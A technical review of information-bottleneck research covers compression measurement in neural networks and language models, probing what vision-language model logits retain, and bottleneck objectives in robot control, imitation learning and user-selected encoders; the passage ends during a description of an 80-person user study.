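An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same hidden activity. If the inputs are continuous, I(X;Z) is generally infinite, as Amjad and Geiger proved for many common networks. If there are only 4,096 inputs and each produces a slightly different activity, I(X;Z) is exactly 12 bits. Neither value changes during training, so measuring I(X;Z) can't reveal a compression phase.

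To get a number that changes, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin the activity fell into. Saxe and colleagues show what this does with a single tanh neuron. Its input X is Gaussian with variance 1, and its activity is tanh(wX), where w is a weight. With 30 bins, the measured information about the input comes to:

- about 2.6 bits at w = 0.1, where most of the activity falls into a few bins near zero
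- about 4.9 bits at w = 1, where it spreads over all the bins
- about 1.15 bits at w = 100, where nearly all of it falls into the two outermost bins.

Weights usually grow during training, so the measured information rises and then falls. But tanh never gives two different inputs the same value, so the exact activity still determines X at all three weights. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for half the inputs. As w grows, its outputs for the other half spread over more and more bins of a given width, so the measured information keeps rising.

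Binning acts much like noise added to the activity after the network has computed it. The network contains no such noise, so the experimenter chooses how much to add. This added noise also makes networks hard to compare. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ to get a hidden value, and multiplies that by w₂ to get its output. Changing w₁ from 1 to 10 and w₂ from 1 to 0.1 leaves every output unchanged. But if Gaussian noise of variance 1 is added to the hidden value, the same change raises its information about a standard Gaussian input from 0.5 bits to 3.3.

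Ordinary training can still discard irrelevant information. Saxe and colleagues also built a task in which only some inputs mattered. As the network learned the relevant inputs, the hidden layer's information about the irrelevant ones fell, even though its total information about the input could keep rising. Measuring information about the irrelevant inputs is therefore a better way to check whether a network has discarded a tablecloth's colour, because the total can rise or fall whether or not the colour is kept.

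### Language models and the bottleneck bound

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, argue that the two phases do occur in large language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). A model turns each token into a long vector that its successive layers revise, and Z stands for these vectors. The earlier binning method would need far too much memory at this scale, so they use a softer version:

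1. Scale every vector to length 1, which keeps its direction and discards its size.
2. Pick 100 random directions as reference points.
3. Assign each vector partly to every reference point, with larger shares for the points closest in direction.
4. Average the shares over all tokens and compute the entropy of the result.
5. Do the same for each group of vectors that share a value of X, and subtract the average entropy of the groups from the overall entropy.

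Suppose there are two reference points. Half the tokens are "cat", which always gets shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and half are "dog", which always gets 0.1 and 0.9. Averaged over all tokens, the shares are equal, so their entropy is 1 bit. Each word's own shares have an entropy of 0.469 bits. The estimate is the difference, 0.531 bits, but the true value is 1 bit because the vector identifies the word perfectly.

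Step 3 therefore serves the same purpose as the bins, and it limits the estimate to log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits per layer. Across the open models Conklin and colleagues compared, the highest token-level value was 15 per cent of the maximum, about 1 bit. Discarding length avoids the problem of the saturated tanh neuron, but other artefacts are still possible. For example, adding the same large vector to every representation would bring all the directions closer together and lower the estimate without destroying any information. Conklin and colleagues say they are estimating entropy relative to a fixed sample of data, in order to compare models, and don't claim to recover the true entropy.

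X is the text before a given point and Y is the text after it. Y includes more than the next token because training also adjusts a token's vector to help predict later ones. Whole contexts rarely repeat, so X and Y keep only the nearest one, two, three or four tokens. Most estimates use 10,000 samples from C4, a broad collection of web text.

They mainly studied OLMo2, a family of models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. In the version with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), information about the preceding and following tokens rose at first. As the prediction error began to level off, information about the preceding token fell while information about the following token held steady. With contexts of three or four tokens, both fell. The 32-billion version followed a similar path, but the 1-billion version drifted slowly away from the bound after the initial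 rise.

Models from other developers followed this pattern less closely. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, resembled the small OLMo2. In the Pythia family, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, but the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding at the end of training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia had too little training, since Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for even the smallest OLMo2. The two phases also appeared in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 with 50 reference points instead of 100, and with two other datasets.

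They then compared finished models. Their measure of "optimality" is I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z), the information about what follows per bit of information about what came before. Across 47 open models from six families, they correlated it with average performance on six benchmarks:

| Measured in the model | Rank correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Information about the preceding token | −0.38 |
| Information about the following token | 0.08 |
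| Optimality | 0.52 |
| Information about which of two responses people preferred | 0.76 |

A correlation of 0.52 accounts for about 27 per cent of the variation in the models' ranks, which is notable because the text used was unrelated to the benchmarks. However, models in the same family share much of their design and training data, so the 47 models amount to fewer than 47 independent cases, and nobody tested whether changing a model's compression changes its performance. Optimality did not predict how well models follow precise instructions (0.07), though preference information did to some extent (0.39).

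### How close to optimal?

This study measures optimality against the straight line I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z). Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is generally looser than the true information curve, which they could not compute for the largest vocabularies. Kolchinsky and colleagues found that the curve follows this line when the target is a function of the observation, but the next word in a text is not a function of the previous one. In the mug task, where the person's answer is also uncertain, the minimal sufficient code has an optimality of 0.266/1.5, or 0.18, and no code can score above 0.32. A representation can therefore have a low ratio even when it contains no unnecessary information.

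For short contexts, the line isn't a strict limit. The data processing inequality guarantees I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z) only when all of Z's information about Y comes through X. In the phrase "salt and pepper", the vector at "and" can carry information about "pepper" that comes from "salt". If X is only the token "and", that information counts toward I(Z;Y) but not I(X;Z).

Conklin and colleagues report that models come closer to the line as the context widens, and suggest that text before and after a point becomes harder to tell apart at the level of phrases. Sparse data would also make models appear closer to the line. If every four-token sequence occurred only once in the sample, grouping vectors by the text before or after them would put each vector in its own group. The two estimates would then be identical and the ratio would be exactly 1, whatever the model had learned. Conklin and colleagues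 treat the four-token estimates as unreliable, however, and the benchmark correlations for optimality given above come from single tokens, where sparsity matters least.

The measured changes are still informative because the method stayed the same throughout training. They support the claim that, during training, these models separate neighbouring tokens less sharply relative to what they keep about the text that follows. They don't show that a model has discarded everything it could.

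### What survives in the output

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) looked for specific pieces of irrelevant information. They showed images to three models that accept pictures and text (Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B) and asked for a one-word answer to whether each image contained a certain object. Some images were computer-generated scenes of three to ten coloured shapes, and others were photographs. The researchers also added varying amounts of noise and blur.

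A one-word reply of yes or no can carry at most one bit. Before choosing the word, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Fedzechkina and colleagues trained probes, mostly simple linear predictors, to recover facts about the image from these scores and from the hidden layers. They tested the probes on images not used in training.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, information reappears quickly as more logits become available. The middle set has two logits per layer, or between 66 and 82 logits depending on the model in the study. The last column uses the same tokens, but only the 20 highest scores for each reply are visible, as in many commercial interfaces.

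| Fact about the image | Baseline | Best hidden layer | 2 logits | 66–82 logits | Largest set | Only 20 visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object in the question | 12% | 85% | 14% | 85% | 85% | 45% |
| Size of that object | 50% | 89% | 56% | 81% | 87% | 66% |
| Whether a photograph includes a person | 50% | 94% | 50% | 73% | 92% | 52% |
| Number of other objects (average error) | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.78 | 1.27 | 0.84 | 1.58 |

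The colour figures overstate how much unneeded information the network keeps, because the question often names the colour ("Is there a blue sphere?"). But a separate analysis found that colour, size and material could still be recovered, though less accurately, when the question didn't mention them. The probes for the person give clearer evidence, because they used only questions about other things.

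The two logits for "yes" and "no" alone retain almost none of this information. Fedzechkina and colleagues describe the pair as containing mainly information that alters the answer, such as how noisy the image is, but their probes recovered little even of that. The probes identified which of three kinds of noise was present 37 per cent of the time for Qwen3-VL-8B, barely above the 33 per cent expected from guessing, and about half the time for the other two models.

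They also compared the final logits with the "yes" and "no" scores at every layer, which they read using the tuned lens, a tool that requires access to the model's internals. With equal numbers of scores, the final logits revealed about as much about the object in the question and somewhat less about the rest of the scene. An outsider needs relatively few queries to extract this information. On two of the tasks, the probes did better than guessing after 100 queries and levelled off at around 5,000.

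### Whether the two studies conflict

Taken literally, two findings about what trained models retain conflict. Conklin and colleagues describe training as retaining only the information relevant to a model's objectives, while Fedzechkina and colleagues could recover whether a person was present from the reply to a question about something else. The measurements are compatible, because the first study estimates average information about neighbouring tokens and the second checks whether a trained probe can find one particular fact.

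A representation can do well on the first test and badly on the second. Suppose a model with 5,120-dimensional vectors, the size of the largest OLMo2, records whether a person is present by shifting a vector forwards or backwards along a fixed direction by 1 per cent of its length. If nothing else varies along that direction, a linear probe can recover the fact perfectly, giving up to one bit of information. With 100 random reference points, the same shift would typically add less than a thousandth of a bit to the estimate.

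The studies also assume different targets. The person in the photograph is irrelevant to the question "Is there a bicycle?" but matters to a model that may next have to describe the whole scene. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that the right bottleneck target for a general-purpose model is an open question. Conklin's companion essay to the language-model study, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, suggests that training a finished model further on human preferences changes the target, so that information useful only for continuing raw text drops out. The study itself found more preference information after such training, though less consistently in the Gemma models than in the Llama models. Complexity changed little, so there was no sign of a net loss of information.

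The hidden layers may keep so much information because future questions could require it. This explanation is less convincing for the final logits, which are used only to choose the next token. The extra information there seems to remain because training did not reward removing it.

A designer building a robot on a pretrained model of this kind should assume that the tablecloth's colour is in the model's representation, and possibly in its output scores too. Passing on only the most likely word would limit each answer to one bit, although sampling the reply many times reveals the scores again. Training a further layer on the robot's own task, with an explicit penalty, addresses the problem more directly. The designer can then probe for the colour, but a failed linear probe doesn't prove that the colour is gone.

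## Bottlenecks in robot control and imitation

In the mug task, all 16 scenes were equally likely whatever the robot did, but a robot that acts over time partly determines what it will observe next. It needs to know about the laptop if it takes the short cut past it, but not if it carries the mug around the far side of the desk. A robot whose representation leaves out the laptop is safe only on the longer route. So the information a robot has to keep depends on its policy (its rule for choosing actions), and the information it keeps limits which policies it can follow safely.

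### Sufficiency for control

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to earn a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, ask which training objectives guarantee a representation good enough for this. They assume that the agent observes the full state S of its world, and they define two standards:

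- A representation is π\*-sufficient if it gives two states the same code only when the optimal policy acts the same way in both.
- It is Q\*-sufficient if it gives two states the same code only when every action has the same Q-value in both. The Q-value of an action is the return to expect from taking it now and acting optimally afterwards.

Suppose a robot should slow down beside both a laptop and a paper napkin, but hurrying loses 10 points beside the laptop and 1 beside the napkin. Merging the two scenes preserves the best action but not the Q-values. Rakelly and colleagues favour the stricter standard, Q\*-sufficiency, because of an earlier proof about Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates Q-values. Q-learning converges to the optimal policy on a Q\*-sufficient representation, but may never find that policy on one that is only π\*-sufficient, even though the representation can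 express it.

Many methods learn a representation before anyone specifies a reward, by maximizing the mutual information between things the agent can record. Write Z_t for the representation at time t and A_t for the action. Three common objectives are:

- forward information, I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t), which measures how well the current representation and action predict the next representation
- state-only information, I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t), which leaves out the action
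- inverse information, I(A_t; Z_{t+k} | Z_t), which measures how well an earlier and a later representation identify the action taken at the earlier time

Rakelly and colleagues prove that maximizing forward information gives a sufficient representation for every reward function, and that maximizing state-only transition information or inverse information may not.

Rakelly (2022), in an article of the same title, illustrates the problem with state-only information using a car that has to find its way to a city. The following version has four junctions: North, South, East and West. At North, a left turn leads to East and a right turn to West. At South it is the other way round. From East or West, every turn leads to North or South. The reward is at East. The training data come from a car that turns left or right at random, so it visits all four junctions equally often.

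| Representation | I(Z;S) | State-only information | Forward information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four junctions | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| North and South merged | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| North and South merged, East and West merged | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

When the representation keeps all four junctions separate, the next junction has 2 bits of entropy, and knowing the current one leaves 1 bit of uncertainty because the turn is random. The state-only information is the difference, 1 bit. Merging North and South lowers the entropy to 1.5 bits and the remaining uncertainty to 0.5 bits, so the difference is still 1 bit. But the car has to turn left at North and right at South to reach East, and the merged representation doesn't distinguish the two. In Rakelly and colleagues' own four-state example, planning with the merged representation achieved half the optimal return.

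A bottleneck makes this worse because all three representations maximize state-only information, so a penalty on I(Z;S) selects the smallest, which can't distinguish the junction with the reward from the one opposite. The result also depends on the policy that collected the data. If the car had always turned left, merging North and South would have reduced the state-only information from 2 bits to 1, and the objective would have kept them separate.

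Inverse information fails when the reward depends on something the agent doesn't control. In Rakelly's example, a car approaches a traffic light. The car's positions before and after an action show whether it stopped or went, so the representation can omit the light's colour. Requiring the representation to predict the immediate reward as well doesn't help, because that reward is the same at a red light and a green one until the car acts. If a mug-carrying robot were trained this way, its representation could keep the tilt of the mug, which the robot controls, but omit the laptop.

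Rakelly and colleagues tested the objectives in a video game where a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them, and then trained agents on their representations. The inverse-information encoder captured the fruit's position poorly, and agents trained on it learned more slowly and ended with lower returns. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. A decoder given the state-only representation did only about as well as chance at predicting whether the gripper was open. Forward information worked in both versions, and adding random coloured circles to the background increased its advantage.

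A drawback of forward information is that it preserves everything predictable, including objects nowhere near the road. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no smaller representation is sufficient for every possible task. If they are right, a designer who wants a smaller one has to supply information about the task through a cost function, a reward or demonstrations.

### Grouping states by what an expert does

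Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, used an expert's behaviour as the target. A state abstraction φ assigns each state s to a group φ(s), and the agent chooses its actions knowing only the group. Ideally, they would minimize

number of groups + β · E[V_E(s) − V_φ(s)]

where V_E(s) and V_φ(s) are the returns that the expert and the agent can expect from state s. They knew of no efficient way to do this, so they minimized a form of the information bottleneck instead:

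H(φ(S)) + β · E[KL(π_E(a|s) ‖ π_φ(a|φ(s)))]

Here π_E and π_φ are the expert's and the agent's action probabilities. Because φ is deterministic, the entropy H(φ(S)) equals I(S;φ(S)), the usual complexity term. Abel and colleagues prove that a function of this objective is an upper bound on the ideal objective. The bound can be very loose, and the part that converts differences in action into lost return gives no useful limit once the average divergence reaches ½.

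The algorithm follows the three steps of Tishby and colleagues' method, except that it assigns each state to a single group. It always weights states by how often the expert visits them, which avoids the circularity between policy and representation during training. However, the trained agent may reach states that the expert rarely visited.

One experiment used an 11 × 11 grid divided into four rooms, where an agent travels from the bottom left corner to the top right. The expert followed the optimal policy but took a random action 5 per cent of the time. With a single group of states, the agent's return was about 0.45 below the expert's. With two groups it came close to the expert, and at β above about 1 it matched the expert. One abstraction had four groups that corresponded roughly to directions: the agent moved up everywhere in one group and right everywhere in another. Larger values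 of β produced more groups but no better policy.

A version that assigned states to groups at random, with learned probabilities, did not improve until β reached 1. This is expected from the objective, because no bottleneck code scores better than a single group at any β below 1. Abel and colleagues suspect instead that this version faced a harder search. The deterministic algorithm did improve below 1, presumably because it stopped at local optima that happened to give better policies.

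Abel and colleagues reject the seemingly minimal abstraction, one group of states per action, partly because it makes learning harder. This difficulty reflects the same gap between π\*-sufficiency and Q\*-sufficiency. They leave open how different groupings affect the speed of learning.

They also extended the method to the Atari game Breakout with a 25-dimensional variational encoder. The reward rose with β but stayed below the expert's. To see what the codes contained, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the game screens. The reconstructions at β = 2,048 preserved the position of the paddle and the shape of the bricks, much of which was missing at β = 2.

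### A bottleneck between the state and the controller

Pacelli and Majumdar (2018), in *Task-Driven Estimation and Control via Information Bottlenecks*, dispensed with the expert and used the cost of the task itself, but their method required an explicit model of the robot's sensors and dynamics. Nobody has such a model for camera images, so Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*, replaced it with reinforcement learning. Their network combines each new observation with its previous code to compute the next code z_t, and the controller sees only z_t. With s_t for the state of the world, training minimizes

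β · E[total cost] + Σ_t I(s_t; z_t)

A larger β puts more weight on the task, as in Tishby and colleagues' objective. The information term concerns the state of the world rather than the pixels. In the ball-catching task below, this means the positions and speeds of the robot and the ball.

They estimated the information with a method called mutual information neural estimation, or MINE. A second network, T, gives a score to pairs of a state and a code. Some are true pairs that occurred together, while others are shuffled pairs that combine a state with a code from a different run. For any T, in nats,

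I(S;Z) ≥ average of T over true pairs − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

Training T to increase the right side tightens the bound. Suppose the state is a fair coin toss and the code is a copy of it. If T is 1 for matching pairs and 0 for the rest, the estimate is 1 − ln((e + 1)/2) = 0.38 nats, or 0.55 bits. If T is 3 for matching pairs and still 0 for the rest, the estimate rises to 0.93 bits, close to the true value of 1 bit. If T is the same for every pair, the estimate is zero.

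MINE's bound lies below the true information, unlike the KL term in a variational bottleneck, so a low estimate may only mean that the network T failed to detect what the code contains. Pacelli and Majumdar's theorem limits the cost of a policy in a changed environment, but they acknowledge that it needs an overestimate of the information, and they rely on experiments to show that MINE works well enough in practice.

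In one experiment, a robot moving along a line has five steps to reach a goal at 3 metres, with a wall at 0 metres and a lava pit beyond 5 metres. It starts at a random position and receives a noisy reading of its position and speed. The table gives the average cost for a policy trained without the information term and for the task-driven policy.

| Variance of the sensor noise | Standard policy | Task-driven policy |
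|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (as in training) | 31.0 | 36.2 |
| 0.01 | 35.7 | 36.0 |
| 0.1 | 66.3 | 36.2 |
| 1 | 172.4 | 37.4 |

The bottleneck changes the robot's behaviour as well as its representation. The standard policy drives straight to the goal, while the task-driven policy drives left until it hits the wall and then moves right a fixed distance, wherever it started. Hitting the wall puts the robot in a known position, so it hardly needs its sensor. This route is longer, so the policy performs worse than the standard one when the sensor is good.

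In another experiment, a robot used a simulated camera to catch a ball. Without added noise, the standard policy missed by 8.5 centimetres on average and the task-driven policy by 18.4. With heavy image noise, the standard policy missed by 187 centimetres and the task-driven policy by 27. The task-driven policy also performed better on six of seven unfamiliar backgrounds, though on two of those backgrounds its results implied an average miss of more than a metre.

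The last task was to grasp a mug using depth images. Both policies trained on a limited range of mug rotations. When the test allowed any rotation, the standard policy's failure rate rose from 10.7 to 18.2 per cent, and the task-driven policy's rose from 9.4 to 13.2 per cent. When the mug's position varied over a wider area instead, both policies failed about 36 per cent of the time. We would expect this if the bottleneck had removed some information about rotation, which hardly matters for grasping a nearly round object, and kept information about position. All three tasks were simulations, and the only comparison was with a policy trained without the bottleneck.

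### Compressing whole sequences

Pacelli and Majumdar add up the information at each time step separately, which charges the robot again for facts it could have predicted. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, apply the bottleneck to whole sequences instead. They maximize the expected return subject to

I(s_{1:∞}; z_{1:∞}) ≤ C

where C is the number of bits that the policy may use in an episode. A variational bound turns this into a cost at each step:

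log φ(z_t|s_t) − log m(z_t|z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

The encoder φ determines the distribution of the code. The distribution m replaces the usual fixed prior and comes from a small world model, a network that predicts the next code from the current code and action. Eysenbach and colleagues explain that, in effect, only the bits in an observation that the agent had not predicted are counted.

Suppose a self-driving car encodes the gap to the car ahead as a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. If the prior is a standard Gaussian, the KL divergence from the prior is 3.3 bits at every step, even when nothing changes. If the model instead predicts a prior with mean 1.8 and the same standard deviation, the divergence falls to 0.12 bits. If the other car then brakes and the encoded mean drops to 0.5 while the predicted mean stays at 1.8, the divergence for that step rises to 4.9 bits.

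The agent subtracts λ times this quantity from its reward, so it can also use fewer bits by avoiding situations that are hard to predict. In simulated driving, the compressed policies overtook fewer cars and stayed farther behind the car in front. They used more bits per observation when another car was within 15 metres.

At 0.3 bits per observation on a simulated walking task, the method achieved a return of 3,562. A bottleneck with a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps, achieved 1,978, and two simpler bottlenecks achieved about 530. Compressed policies also did better when observations were missing, when an adversary perturbed the agent's observations, and when the simulated robot became heavier or the floor more slippery. Their main drawback is that policies with few bits often have lower returns on the task they were trained for.

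A theorem supports the results on missing observations. A policy that acts only on its own predictions earns at most R_max√(C/2) less than one that receives observations, where R_max is the highest possible return and C is the total information the policy uses from observations over an episode. But the bound is uninformative once C exceeds 2 nats, which a policy using 0.3 bits per observation reaches in about ten observations. For longer episodes, the evidence comes from the experiments.

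The method also produced sparse codes. At 0.3 bits per observation, the policy used only 2 of its 50 coordinates. That gives a person fewer numbers to look at, but Eysenbach and colleagues don't report what the two coordinates represented. They use "predictable" to mean predictable by the agent's own model. A cautious driver may well be easier for people to predict too, but the experiments didn't test this.

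### Behaviour cloning for manipulation

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions, with no reward and no trial and error. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning*, carried out the broadest test of a bottleneck in this setting. Each of their policies has four stages:

1. Separate encoders process the camera images, the robot's own joint or gripper readings, and any written instruction.
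2. The policy joins their outputs into one vector, X.
3. A fusion module turns X into the representation Z.
4. A policy head computes the action from Z.

The bottleneck sits between X and Z, where one penalty covers all the inputs together and still works if the image encoder is frozen. The loss is

β I(X;Z) + ‖predicted action − expert's action‖²

Here β weights compression, the opposite of Tishby and colleagues' convention. Bai and colleagues estimated I(X;Z) with MINE and mostly used β values between 0.0001 and 0.005.

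The simulated tests used two benchmarks. In CortexBench, each policy learned one of 14 tasks, such as opening a drawer, moving a pen with a robotic hand or making a simulated figure walk. In LIBERO, each policy had to follow written instructions for several of 40 tasks involving household objects. The numbers are average success rates in per cent over three training runs.

| Benchmark | Model | Without bottleneck | With bottleneck |
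|---|---|---|---|
| CortexBench | ResNet | 73.4 | 78.1 |
| CortexBench | ViT | 33.3 | 35.5 |
| CortexBench | R3M | 44.7 | 46.0 |
| CortexBench | Voltron | 47.7 | 51.0 |
| CortexBench | VC-1 | 57.0 | 59.3 |
| CortexBench | MPI | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| LIBERO | BC-MLP | 16.8 | 25.7 |
| LIBERO | BC-RNN | 15.4 | 20.5 |
| LIBERO | BC-Transformer | 48.4 | 52.6 |
| LIBERO | BC-VILT | 48.2 | 53.8 |

Every average rose, but across the 84 combinations of model and task in CortexBench, the bottleneck did better in 56, worse in 19 and the same in 9. The researchers kept the best-scoring checkpoint from each CortexBench run and used different values of β for different tasks. If they chose β using the same trials that they report, the comparison favours the bottleneck, because it was tried with several settings and the baseline with only one. The LIBERO results are stronger in that they come from the final checkpoint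 and improved for every model on all four groups of tasks, but they varied widely between training runs. For example, BC-MLP's success rate on one group rose from 19 to 31.5 per cent, with standard deviations of 12 and 11 points.

The gains were largest where Bai and colleagues expected the most redundancy. In the TriFinger simulator, the image contains little besides the robot and one object, and ResNet improved by only 0.7 points. On LIBERO tasks with different goals, BC-VILT improved from 76.2 to 83.8 per cent while its estimated I(X;Z) fell to a quarter of its original value. It gained less on tasks that depend on spatial relations, and the researchers suggest that strong compression can disrupt these relations. The longest tasks were hard for these small models with or without compression. With a larger policy head that generates actions by diffusion, success on those tasks rose from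 78 to 84 per cent.

More demonstrations didn't always help. On the LIBERO tasks that vary the object, BC-VILT without a bottleneck succeeded 56.2 per cent of the time after 10 demonstrations per task but only 43 per cent of the time after 45. Adding the bottleneck raised the success rate with 45 demonstrations to 52 per cent, which recovered most of the loss but not all of it. Bai and colleagues suspect that the quality and distribution of the data caused the drop.

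They tested how sensitive the method was to the weight β by varying it from 0.0001 to 0.01 for BC-VILT on three of the LIBERO groups. Compression helped within a certain range, and the best value differed between groups. Values around 0.0001 gave the steadiest improvement.

The trials on a real robot used an arm with a gripper and one camera. For the single-task trials, the researchers trained a VC-1 policy on 25 demonstrations of picking up an object or 50 of putting it in a bowl. For the trials with instructions, they trained CogAct on 800 demonstrations. CogAct is a vision-language-action model, which takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. These trials included distracting objects and unfamiliar combinations of object and bowl. The bottleneck raised the success rate in most cases, but each task had only ten trials, so one extra success added ten percentage points.

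It's not clear that the penalty works by reducing the number of bits. As Bai and colleagues describe it, the fusion module is a deterministic function of continuous features, so by Amjad and Geiger's result I(X;Z) is probably infinite. If it is, a bound on generalization error that depends on I(X;Z), such as the one Bai and colleagues cite, guarantees nothing. MINE gives a finite estimate because it measures only what a small network can detect. The results support using MINE's estimate as a penalty, but they don't show that the representation is close to minimal. The main tables compare each model only with a version without the penalty, so they don't show whether added noise or another simple regularizer would have worked as well.

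Bai and colleagues did not test vision-language-action models systematically because of the computing required. *FiberTune* (2026) and *CRAFT* (2026), both on fine-tuning these models, cite Tishby and colleagues' original paper on the information bottleneck, as does *IronMan* (2026), on information-constrained learning from video and actions. These citations don't establish that compression helps such models, and the CogAct trials provide only a little direct evidence that it does.

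### Whether the representations matched a person's

These researchers measured returns, costs and success rates, often under conditions that differed from training. None measured how well a representation matched φ_H or asked a person to read one. Rakelly and colleagues came closest to Bobu and colleagues' recovery test. They trained decoders to find the fruit and the gripper's state, both of which a human player would also watch. But they chose those facts themselves, and because the decoders were neural networks, a decoder's success would not mean that a person could find the facts in the representation.

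Other results can be inspected visually. Abel and colleagues could colour the groups on a map of the four rooms, and most people would recognize the pattern as "go up here, go right there". Bai and colleagues show with attention maps that the bottleneck shifts a policy's attention from the background to the robot arm and the target object. This suggests that the policy uses sensible parts of the image, but it doesn't show which facts about the object the representation contains.

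A robot can perform a task well while representing less than a person would want it to. The policy that bumps into the wall copes well with a bad sensor because its actions barely depend on the robot's position. Someone standing nearby would probably want to know how far the robot is from the lava, but a code with little information about position can't provide a reliable answer. A robot can often lift a mug without knowing exactly where the handle points, but the person it hands the mug to may care a great deal about the handle's direction. The designer could encourage the robot to represent that direction by adding it to the cost function, but would first have to find out that it matters to the person.

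## Letting people choose how much detail a model keeps

How far to compress a representation depends on its use, which is often unknown when training begins. A network that identifies birds might later serve a birdwatcher who cares about species, or a six-year-old who only wants to tell red birds from yellow ones. Peng and colleagues, who developed the discrete encoder with an entropy penalty, postpone the decision until someone has a task. They train encoders that range from fine to coarse, show the person what each one can distinguish, and let them pick.

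### Saving encoders at many levels of detail

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an encoder on detailed labels, such as species, until it classifies well.
2. Gradually raise the entropy penalty until the codes carry no information, and save copies of the encoder along the way.
3. Show the user the prototypes that several of the saved encoders use.
4. Freeze the encoder the user picks, and train a small new network to predict the new labels from its codes.

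The last step is a form of fine-tuning, and it has to work with few examples because the user may have to label them by hand.

The method assumes that the original labels Y_p contain everything the observations reveal about the new labels Y_t, that is, I(X;Y_t) = I(Y_p;Y_t). Species labels meet this condition if the new task is to separate plants, animals and fungi. The child's task may not meet it, since males and females of one species often differ in colour. In that case the encoder has to learn to represent colour through the reconstruction term in its training objective.

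Peng and colleagues gave their encoders 1,000 or 2,000 prototypes and relied on the penalty to reduce the number in use. A designer could also directly set the size of the codebook, the set of available prototypes. *Task-Driven Discrete Representation Learning* (2025) recommends a small codebook for seeing global patterns and a larger one for finer groupings. Storing a separate encoder for every level is clumsy, and Peng and colleagues hope for a single model that supports several levels. *Flexible Variational Information Bottleneck* (2024) pursues a similar aim for continuous codes by getting a range of compression levels from one training run.

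### Why scarce labels favour a coarser code

Suppose the new task has three equally common groups, and an encoder uses 30 equally common prototypes, ten for each group. One labelled example per group tells the new network about only three prototypes. If it guesses at random for the other 27, it is right 10 + 90/3 = 40 per cent of the time. The same calculation for other encoders gives:

| Prototypes in use | One label per group | 50 labels per group |
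|---|---|---|
| 30 (ten per group) | 40% | over 99% |
| 6 (two per group) | 67% | 100% |
| 3 (one per group) | 100% | 100% |
| 2 (two groups share one) | 67% | 67% |

Real networks do better with fine codes than this example suggests, because neighbouring prototypes often belong to the same group. But it shows why accuracy should peak at an intermediate level of detail when labels are scarce, and why the peak should flatten with more labels.

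Peng and colleagues found this pattern on three of the tasks they tried. They pretrained five models of each type and fine-tuned each saved encoder ten times.

| Dataset | Original labels | New task | Best level with few labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 10 kinds of clothing | tops, shoes, other | intermediate |
| CIFAR100 | 100 kinds of object | living or non-living | intermediate |
| CIFAR100 | 100 kinds of object | 20 groups | finest |
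| iNaturalist | 1,010 species | plants, animals, fungi | intermediate |

On the clothing task, with one labelled picture per group, the categorical encoder peaked at about 70 per cent accuracy and the original VQ-VIB at 55. A β-VAE peaked at 40 per cent, the same score as always answering "top", since four of the ten kinds are tops. When the groups were living and non-living things, the categorical encoder again reached about 70 per cent, while the β-VAE barely exceeded the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

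More labels narrowed the gap. With 50 examples per group, the finest encoders did almost as well as the best. On the original 1,010 species, the β-VAE overtook the categorical encoder with enough labels, because it preserved distinctions that the prototypes had lost. All the baselines were compression methods, so the results don't show how an ordinary network without a bottleneck would have done.

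One-example results are easy to get wrong. When Peng and colleagues trained a network on two positive examples and no negative ones, it sometimes classified both kinds almost perfectly, apparently because its random starting weights happened to suit the encoder. Rescaling the codes removed the effect, and they used rescaled codes throughout.

The 20-way CIFAR100 task is the exception in the table. Two of its 20 groups are just different sorts of vehicle, and Peng and colleagues say it would be extremely surprising if compression found such arbitrary groups unaided. Even on the clothing task, one coarse encoder merged dresses with T-shirts, pullovers, coats and shirts, although the task puts dresses in "other". The entropy penalty controls how many distinctions the encoder keeps, but what it merges depends on its training labels and on what looks alike. A person can therefore choose only among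 the groupings that the encoder happened to form.

### Could the choice be automatic?

Peng and colleagues argue that a person should choose the level of detail because automatic selection fails when labels are scarce. They tested a standard method of setting aside some of the labelled examples, training on the rest, and keeping the encoder that does best on the examples set aside. With two labelled pictures per clothing group and one of them set aside, this method reached 73 per cent, while the best level of detail reached over 80 per cent.

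However, the 80 per cent came from training on both pictures. With one picture for training, even the best level reached only about 70 per cent, so the automatic method seems to have chosen well. Most of the loss probably came from giving up a training example, and retraining on both pictures after choosing the level might recover it. Having a person choose is easier to justify when there is only one example per group, because that example can't be set aside and a person can judge from prototypes without using up any labels.

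### What 80 people chose

Peng and colleagues tested whether people can make this choice by recruiting 80 participants online and dividing them into four groups of 20. Each group worked with either the categorical encoder or the original VQ-VIB, and saw either pictures of its prototypes or a curve of its reconstruction error during training. Participants picked which of four saved versions of the encoder would best sort clothing into given categories. The four came from near the start of training, the point of lowest error, an intermediate point, and the end of training.

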